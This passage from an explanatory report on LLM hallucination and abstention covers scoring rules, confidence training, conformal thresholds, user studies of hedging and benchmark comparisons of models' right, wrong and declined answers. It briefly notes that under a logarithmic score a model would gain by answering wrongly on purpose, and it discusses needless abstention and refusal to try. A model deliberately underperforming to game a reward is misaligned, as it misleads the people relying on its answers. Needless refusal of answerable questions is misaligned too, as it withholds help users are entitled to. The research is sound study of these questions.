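| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest, at p², when q equals p, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

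Not every scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model would score higher by answering incorrectly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many HotpotQA questions to create uncertainty. Each cell shows the result with the ordinary correctness reward, then with the Brier term added.

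| Training data and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same dataset | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics, similar problems | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

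Calibration improved a lot, with little change in accuracy. The model trained with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which suggests that its stated confidence was nearly 100% almost every time. No confidence threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding the Brier term makes a threshold useful, though the calibration error on other datasets is still large, at 0.21 to 0.25.

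How many errors a threshold removes depends on how well the scores rank the answers, and confidence training did not always give the best ranking. On mathematics, a separate classifier scored 0.78 at ranking the ordinary model's answers, compared with 0.67 for the confidence-trained model. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities scored 0.72, slightly above the confidence-trained model's 0.69. On the other datasets, the confidence-trained model's stated confidences ranked answers better than any of these alternatives.

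The confidence-trained model writes longer responses than the ordinary model, with 249 tokens per question on HotpotQA compared with 92. When instructed to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, it wrote 113 tokens per question and had a calibration error of 0.09. The separate classifier avoids the extra text but requires a second model of the same size.

Damani and colleagues also tried a short warm-up that trained the mathematics model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of uncertainty. This improved calibration, but accuracy on the other datasets fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for accuracy and training for calibration can pull a model's parameters in conflicting directions, and proposes separating the two. This is consistent with the formula above, which shows where the reward is highest but not whether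 training will get there.

### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what the confidence ratings given by eight released models measure. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The model was told about this choice only after it had given the rating.

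The ratings predicted the later choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the ranking scale above. In the four models without reasoning, the ratings scored only 0.51 to 0.68 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80.

A gap like this could arise even if the ratings measured only correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, its ratings will predict perfectly when it abstains but only imperfectly whether it is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the models without reasoning would abstain (median 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

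Kumaran found the same pattern inside Gemma 4, an open Google model. A simple classifier scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later abstain, using the model's internal activity from just after it answered and before it was given the option to abstain. A classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct scored only 0.66.

A threshold on these ratings would therefore partly reproduce the model's tendencies in what it answers, including its mistakes. In models without reasoning, token probabilities are the better signal if the developer has access to them. In reasoning models, neither signal was consistently better, perhaps because the answer is often fixed before the model writes the final tokens.

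The two studies are compatible because Kumaran's models hadn't gone through Damani and colleagues' training. Before that training, the base model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also scored only 0.54 on HotpotQA for ranking its answers by confidence. Kumaran suggests training that ties confidence more closely to correctness, and the Brier reward is an attempt at this. Running Kumaran's two-stage test on a model trained with that reward would show whether the training changes what the model's stated confidence measures.

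### Thresholds with a guarantee

With any of these signals, someone still has to pick a threshold. *Conformal abstention* picks one that limits the error rate on future questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to Google's Gemini Pro:

1. The model answers a question, then generates ten more answers. Its confidence is the number of these that agree with the first, as judged by the model itself.
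2. The developer repeats this for n questions with known answers.
3. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which (wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the largest acceptable error rate.

With 99 labelled questions and α at 10%, the threshold can let through nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. The added 1 allows for a wrong answer on the next question. With only eight labelled questions, even zero errors would give 1/9, or 11%, so the system would have to abstain on every question.

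The guarantee is that the probability of a wrong answer to the next question is at most α. It assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. If a developer sets the threshold on trivia and users then ask about case law, the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the error rate, not the risk. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of them wrong has an error rate of 10% but a risk of 50%. The guarantee also averages over subjects, so errors could be much more common in some subjects than in others. It averages over possible sets of labelled questions too, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give stricter versions that hold with, say, 95% probability over those sets, but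 these need a larger safety margin.

The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, because a poor one just leads to more abstentions. On one set of questions that often got long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set α to 10%. With log-probabilities as the signal, the system abstained on 21.9% of the questions and had an error rate of 8.4%. With agreement between answers, it abstained on 11.7% and had an error rate of 8.2%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two signals did about equally well.

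The better signal requires ten extra answers per question and at least one query to compare them. Kalai and colleagues used a similar consistency check that needs only one extra answer. Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats every time.

### What web search changes

A search tool gives the model facts it never learned or can't recall, which can remove most of the tradeoff on short questions. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so errors and abstentions together make up the other 4.9%.

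Search helps less with long answers to specialist questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with instructions to cite sources. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source is wrong or doesn't support them. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error. Each cell shows the rate without search, then with it.

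| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but it didn't improve that model's programming answers or GPT-5.2's answers about legal cases. It was much better at preventing invented sources than at making claims match real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

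These figures resemble risk, but they don't show whether search also made the models say less. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims from each response, however many it contained. In a test on legal cases without search, they varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned and reported how many claims were available to check. With no reasoning, it hallucinated in 46.4% of 1,267 claims. With the most reasoning, it hallucinated in 25.7% of 1,477. GPT-5.2 therefore made fewer errors without making fewer claims, though it used more computation. More reasoning did not help Opus 4.5.

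Search can also weaken abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The drop was largest on questions with missing context, where no document can supply what the user left out. Models often kept searching anyway, so these failures were also among those that used the most computation. Search adds computation and delay to every question that triggers it, even when the model should ask the user what they meant.

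### Less specific answers

A model that doesn't know Einstein's exact birthday may still know that he was born in 1879. Giving only the year avoids a likely error and tells the user more than "I don't know" would.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to give less specific answers when they are less confident. They sampled 20 answers to each training question and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. If the sampled birthdays disagreed on the day and month but 16 gave the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. If the answers shared nothing, it learned to say "I don't know".

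Their scoring rule gives −1 for an error, 0 for an abstention, and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, depending on how far it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, it starts from a span of 1,000 years, so an exact day earns 1 and a year earns

log(1000) / log(1000 × 365) ≈ 0.54.

A model that is certain of the year can therefore score 0.54 by giving it. An exact date with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so it is better only if p is above 77%. If the model isn't certain of the year either, giving the year beats abstaining only when the year is more than 65% likely to be right. The model still needs enough confidence to answer, but it can now give a partial answer.

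Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 points. Some of that gain is automatic, because an answer that gives only the correct year counts as correct even when the full date is known. Ellinger and Groh also compared the trained models with a rule that cuts every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year, with the level chosen to give the best test score. The three smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters) beat this rule, so they had learned something about when to be vague. Ellinger and Groh don't claim the same for the largest model, Gemma 4 31B. Most of the extra work is in training, which needs the 20 samples per question and a way to tell that one answer is a vaguer version of another.

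The same idea applies to each claim in a long answer. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models split their own text into claims and rate their confidence in each. When confidence in a claim was low, the model wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the system kept the most specific version whose confidence was above a threshold. For example, "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in 1897". This improved the area under the risk-coverage curve by up to 36% compared with deleting the doubtful claims. Coverage here is the share of the original information that remains.

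The method adds delay because every response needs several more model calls to split, rate, rewrite and reassemble the text. It also relied mainly on stated confidence, which Kumaran found only loosely tied to correctness, so a better signal might improve the results further.

Neither study removes the tradeoff, since a vaguer answer still leaves something out. But a user who wants to know which century a painter lived in loses nothing when the model omits the day of birth. Existing benchmarks mostly don't measure this benefit. SimpleQA would probably grade "1879" as not attempted if the question asked for the full date, so a model that learned to give vaguer answers would appear to abstain more.

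## Do users and developers want models that abstain?

Human raters give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and users seem to like a system less when it often sounds unsure, though expressions of doubt can help them avoid mistakes. OpenAI's written rules rank declining to answer above giving a wrong answer, but below giving a correct answer with a hedge. Most of the research concerns hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912", so it is only indirect evidence about outright abstention.

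### Raters and reward models

Developers train many chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters pick the better of two responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the language model's responses during training. If raters dislike responses that express doubt, the language model learns to express doubt less often.

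Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in four public datasets in which raters chose between texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favour emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" either, which appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones.

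This bias is small and may be partly justified, because hedged texts may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for the emphatic ones.

A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more heavily. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the usual training formula, a gap of d between two scores means the higher-scored response is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings would therefore mean preferring the plain wording more than 99% of the time. However, the gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers scored only the opening words, while reward models normally score full responses.

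Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separated the effect of confidence from that of quality by having reward models score two copies of the same response. They added a line to each copy stating a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the response. Language models trained on human preferences also reported high confidence more often than the same models before that training.

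Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and the reverse on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response with the confidence line removed, then adds

2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5).

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a response that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores 1 point below. With the retrained reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics problems was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Neither method needs a list of correct answers, but a fluent false answer that the reward model scores highly would still earn a bonus for confidence.

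These experiments used reward models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current reward models. Any remaining bias doesn't prevent developers from training a cautious model, since GPT-5-mini left most SimpleQA questions unanswered.

### What users do with a hedged answer

Zhou and colleagues also had people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI called Marvin. Players gained 1 point if they relied on a right answer from Marvin, lost 1 if they relied on a wrong one, and scored 0 if they chose to look up the answer later. This is the penalty rule with L = 1, applied to a person instead of a model.

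In a first round without points, participants saw only the start of each answer. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often, but after a hedge they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. So people treat plain statements as confident ones, and if a model expresses uncertainty only occasionally, they will take the rest of its answers as confident.

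In the scored game, participants made the right choice 97% of the time when Marvin hedged only its wrong answers. Two other groups saw five badly worded answers among the first 20 and correctly worded ones from then on:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices in the early rounds | Right choices in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers worded emphatically | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers worded as guesses | 66% | 98% |

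Needless hedging did more damage at first, but people recovered from it completely, while they never fully recovered from the confident errors. The exact figures are uncertain because each version of the game had only 25 recruits, but they suggest that too much caution does less lasting damage than too little.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a larger experiment in which 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers.

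| | No AI | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreed with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Searched the web themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 9 points but lowered their wish to use the system by a third of a point. The impersonal hedge had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

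The gain in accuracy depends on how often the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped because they made people trust the system less, and half of its answers were false. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably do harm by making people less likely to rely on correct answers.

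The group without an AI roughly shows what would happen if a system declined every question. These people nearly always searched the web, and they were faster than the group with plain answers (1.6 minutes per question against 2.1) and right more often. For these questions, a system that always abstained would have served users better than one that always gave a plain answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations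 made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") narrowed this gap. But it didn't make the participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overrode the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

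This fits the result of Kim and colleagues, whose participants could search the web. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the user can consult a better source.

### Would abstention drive users away?

Wei Xing, who works on AI optimization at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial case against abstention in an essay for The Conversation in September 2025. Live Science reprinted it as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing was responding to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state error penalties in test questions, and makes two arguments:

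- Users want a confident answer to any question. If ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, many would leave.
- Working out whether an answer is reliable takes much more computation than guessing. Cheaper chips would lower the bill, but guessing would still cost less.

Xing concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

People said they wanted to use Kim and colleagues' system less when it hedged, which supports the first argument, at least in direction. But they said this after eight questions, and the drop depended on how the hedge was worded. The finding doesn't show how many people would stop using a product.

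The 30% figure also seems too high for ordinary use. A model can abstain on most of SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions and still answer nearly everything people normally ask. Many requests, such as rewriting an email, don't call for a specific factual answer. For factual questions, a chatbot with web search can often look up the answer instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues offered 75% confidence as one of several thresholds for tests, not as a rule for when ChatGPT should answer, and a company could choose a much lower one for casual questions. The month before Xing's essay, OpenAI had released GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and people kept using ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence against Xing, because the newer models differed in many other ways. A proper test would give a more cautious model to randomly chosen users and count how many stayed.

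The argument about computation applies to methods that sample many extra answers, but not to small classifiers or models trained to abstain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
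5. a confident wrong answer

This order rules out grading on accuracy alone, which treats the last three as equal. But it doesn't say how sure a model must be before it answers, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Take these invented values:

| | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

A hedged answer is better than no answer when 0.8p − (1 − p) > 0, or when p is above about 56%. A confident answer is better than a hedged one only when p is above about 91%. Without hedging, the model would need p above 75% to answer, so hedging lets it answer questions with p between 56% and 75% that it would otherwise decline. SimpleQA can't measure this benefit because it grades a wrong answer the same whether or not it is hedged.

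OpenAI's examples show that it doesn't want models to simply refuse to try. For a hard mathematics problem, answering "This question is too hard for me" breaks the rules, while describing two failed attempts and offering to continue is only a minor fault. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text, and a model asked for the hash of "gremlin" should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Unnecessary doubt is also a minor fault, as when a model correctly gives the hash of "hello", which is widely published online, but adds "If I remember correctly".

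The 2025 Spec also allows some false claims of ignorance. If a developer tells a chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is that it isn't sure. A model should also act as if it doesn't know when a user probes for dangerous information. These cases are rare in normal use, but they mean that a model that says "I'm not sure" may know the answer.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

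Models don't always follow written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o followed OpenAI's Model Spec on 72% of test prompts, o3 on 80% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, fewer than three per rule on average, so it can't show much about how models follow the rules on uncertainty in particular.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on a fixed ranking, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors to weigh instead of rules. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the honesty properties Anthropic wants include calibration. But Anthropic also writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that it takes the risk of too much caution as seriously as the risk of harm or dishonesty. This gives the model reasons both to admit ignorance and to avoid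 needless abstention, but no numerical threshold for deciding between them.

Microsoft suggests that product designers use first-person hedges to stop people relying too much on AI, citing Kim and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft. It warns that such measures can backfire and recommends testing them with the product's users.

### A trivia question and a drug dose

OpenAI tells its models to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend different thresholds for entertainment and for critical tasks. Under the penalty rule, this means choosing a different L for each question.

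Suppose someone asks a chatbot which year a film came out. A right answer saves them a minute of searching, and a wrong one annoys them as much as losing half a minute would. L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is then 0.5, and the confidence threshold for answering is 33%. A model that is 40% sure should therefore answer, preferably with a hedge.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a liquid painkiller to give a small child. A right answer saves a five-minute call to a pharmacist. A wrong answer may do nothing or may put the child in hospital, and we assume that on average it is as bad as losing 500 minutes. L is then 500/5 = 100, and the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. If the model is 95% sure, answering saves an average of 4.75 minutes through right answers and loses an average of 25 through wrong ones, so the model should send the parent to the pharmacist.

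Both calculations assume that the user has a reliable alternative. If an abstention is worth a points instead of 0, the threshold becomes

t = (L + a)/(1 + L).

Say the parent can't reach a pharmacist and would otherwise guess the dose, with a 60% chance of being right. Then a = 0.6 − 0.4L, and the threshold is 60% however large L is. A model that is 95% sure should now answer, because its answer is better than the parent's guess. (Waiting until morning may be safer than either, which would raise the threshold again.)

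A 99% threshold is also difficult to apply, because checking that a model's "99%" isn't really 98% would take many hundreds of dosing questions with known answers. For questions like these, a developer may do better to have the model look up the official dose every time, however sure it is.

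## Have newer models made fewer errors, or only answered less?

The leading models have given more right answers and fewer wrong ones since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, a test of short, hard questions answered without web search, GPT-5 got 41% right and 49% wrong. A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong. But some releases mainly abstained more, while others mainly answered more and added as many errors as right answers.

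### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a large drop in errors. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for o3. On three sets of open-ended factual questions, the GPT-5 version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing.

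The difference on AA-Omniscience was much smaller. GPT-5's rate of correct answers was 2 points higher than o3's, and its rate of wrong answers was 5 points lower. The two results are compatible, because a model can answer an open-ended question while leaving out doubtful details, such as a date. Each AA-Omniscience question requires one specific fact, so the model has to give an answer or decline.

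### Converting the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model did *not* get right, so converting it to a share of all questions requires the accuracy. Write a for accuracy, h for the hallucination rate and n for the net score (right answers minus wrong ones), all as shares of 1. Then

share of all questions answered wrongly = h × (1 − a) = a − n.

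If only h and n are available, the same equation gives the accuracy:

a = (n + h) / (1 + h).

The model either declined the remaining questions or answered them only partly correctly, and the tables below combine these two groups as "neither". Few answers were partly correct. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It was therefore wrong on 23.8% of all questions, partly correct on 2.4%, and declined 6.6%.

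### OpenAI's models

The first five rows of this table come from exact figures that Jackson and colleagues had published by early 2026. The last row comes from rounded figures published that spring.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.9% | 58% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% | 55% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.6% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 46% | 51% |
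| GPT-5.2 | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% | 51% | 80% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.8% | 41.9% | 6.3% | 45% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |

GPT-5.1 made far fewer errors than GPT-5, mostly by answering less. Its share of right answers fell by 3 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 17. If the only change was that it abstained more, about 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 55% if it had withheld answers at random. The change is an improvement for anyone who considers an error at least a fifth as harmful as a right answer is useful.

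GPT-5.2, by contrast, answered more questions than GPT-5.1, with 6 points more right and 13 points more wrong. Part of this comes from the settings, because Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning effort ("xhigh") than GPT-5.1 ("high"). At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 37.7% right and 37.7% wrong, an error rate 7 points lower than at xhigh. That was still about 6 points higher than GPT-5.1's error rate, with the same accuracy.

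GPT-5.5 answered 13 percentage points more questions correctly than GPT-5.2 and 8 points fewer incorrectly, and it also left fewer unanswered. Its errors therefore fell because it got more questions right, not because it abstained more. Its hallucination rate still rose from 80% to 86%, because it abstained on a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right. Comparing only hallucination rates would make GPT-5.5 look less reliable, even though a smaller share of its answers was false.

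The next large change was GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives it a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an accuracy 4 points higher. The article doesn't give the accuracy itself, but Jackson and colleagues list a net score of 43 for Astra one effort setting lower. If its score at maximum effort was about the same, the formula gives these results:

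| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% |

Astra made half as many errors as Sol, and most of the difference became abstentions or partial answers. If Sol had withheld that many answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points. Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, so Astra must have abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, been able to answer more questions correctly, or both. The estimate of Astra's error rate doesn't depend much on the assumed net score, since a score of 40 would still put it at about 20%.

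### Google's models

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 53.3% | 7.7% | 58% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 29% | 50% |

Google's models first became more accurate, then began to decline more often instead of answering wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 17 points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 points fewer incorrectly, but it declined even less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro and gave 18 points fewer wrong answers.

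This second step is the clearest case in the data of a model answering less with almost no drop in right answers. The share of questions in the "neither" column rose by 18.4 points, while the share of wrong answers fell by 17.8 points. These are net changes, but a model that declined at random would have lost more right answers than wrong ones.

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro, by no more than 2 points, but it gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Gemini's 22.

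### Anthropic's models

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.7% | 32.3% | 41% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.7% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 42% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.4% | 32.9% | 20.7% | 41% | 61% |
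| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 26% | 73% |

Anthropic's models have gradually answered more questions. Sonnet 4 declined or only partly answered more than half. Sonnet 4.5 answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 10 points more incorrectly, so its extra answers were no more accurate than Sonnet 4's. Sonnet 4.6 then answered 8 points more correctly and 4 points fewer incorrectly.

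In the Opus line, versions 4.5 and 4.6 perform nearly the same on this test. The Decoder reports that the later Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, with a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, and a net score 7 points higher. For any plausible starting score, the formula implies that right answers rose by 9 or 10 points and wrong answers by 2 or 3. Most people would accept that exchange despite the higher hallucination rate. A user would prefer Opus 4.8 only if they considered an error at least three times as bad as a right answer is good.

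Fable 5.1, by contrast, answered more questions than Fable 5, but about half of the extra answers were wrong. The shares of questions it got right and wrong each rose by 1.8 points, so its net score stayed level. This counts as progress only if the error penalty L is below 1.

The Fable figures include some answers written by other models. Anthropic sends requests flagged by its safety filters to an Opus model, and when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Opus 4.8 had a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5, so this routing probably made Fable 5 look a little more cautious than it was.

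Second, the figures for a single model have changed over time. At launch, The Decoder reported a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5, which implies that it got 61% right and 21% wrong. By September its accuracy was 65.4%, a rise of about four points, which is larger than the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A change in how many questions went to Opus could explain this, but Artificial Analysis gives no reason. Differences of two or three points between releases are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

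### Low hallucination rates from models that answer little

The models with the lowest hallucination rates are often ones that can answer few questions correctly and decline most of them. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate, less than a third of GPT-5's. With reasoning on, Haiku got 17% of the questions right, 22% wrong and 61% neither. Its hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, it was wrong 55% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.

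MiniCPM5-1B was the extreme case in September 2026, with a hallucination rate of 1%. In the early-2026 results, models with about a billion parameters typically got 4% to 7% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B got a similar share right, it declined to answer more than nine questions in ten.

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the spring of 2026, at 17%. Jackson and colleagues listed the three highest net scores at the time, and the third was 20. Grok 4.20 wasn't among them, so it got at most about 32% of the questions right. The older Grok 4 got 41% right and 38% wrong. The newer model therefore had at least 9 points fewer right answers and at least 20 points fewer wrong ones. A user who checks every answer might prefer the older model.

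A model can also become much more cautious while losing few correct answers. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z AI, answered 29% of questions correctly and 64% incorrectly. Its successor, GLM-5, answered 27% correctly and 25% incorrectly, so it abstained far more often but showed no gain in knowledge. If abstention accounts for the whole difference, 94% of the answers GLM-5 withheld would have been wrong, compared with 69% if it had withheld answers at random. Almost half of the answers it still gave were wrong.

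### The newest results

Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out the easiest ones, so two models can be compared only on the same version. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46.

Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1 with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 is third, with a net score of 46 and the highest accuracy. These convert as follows:

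| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

This resembles the choice between the invented Models A and B. Fable 5.1 answers 9 more questions in every 100 correctly and 17 more wrongly. The two models tie when

L = (68 − 58.6) / (22 − 4.6) ≈ 0.54,

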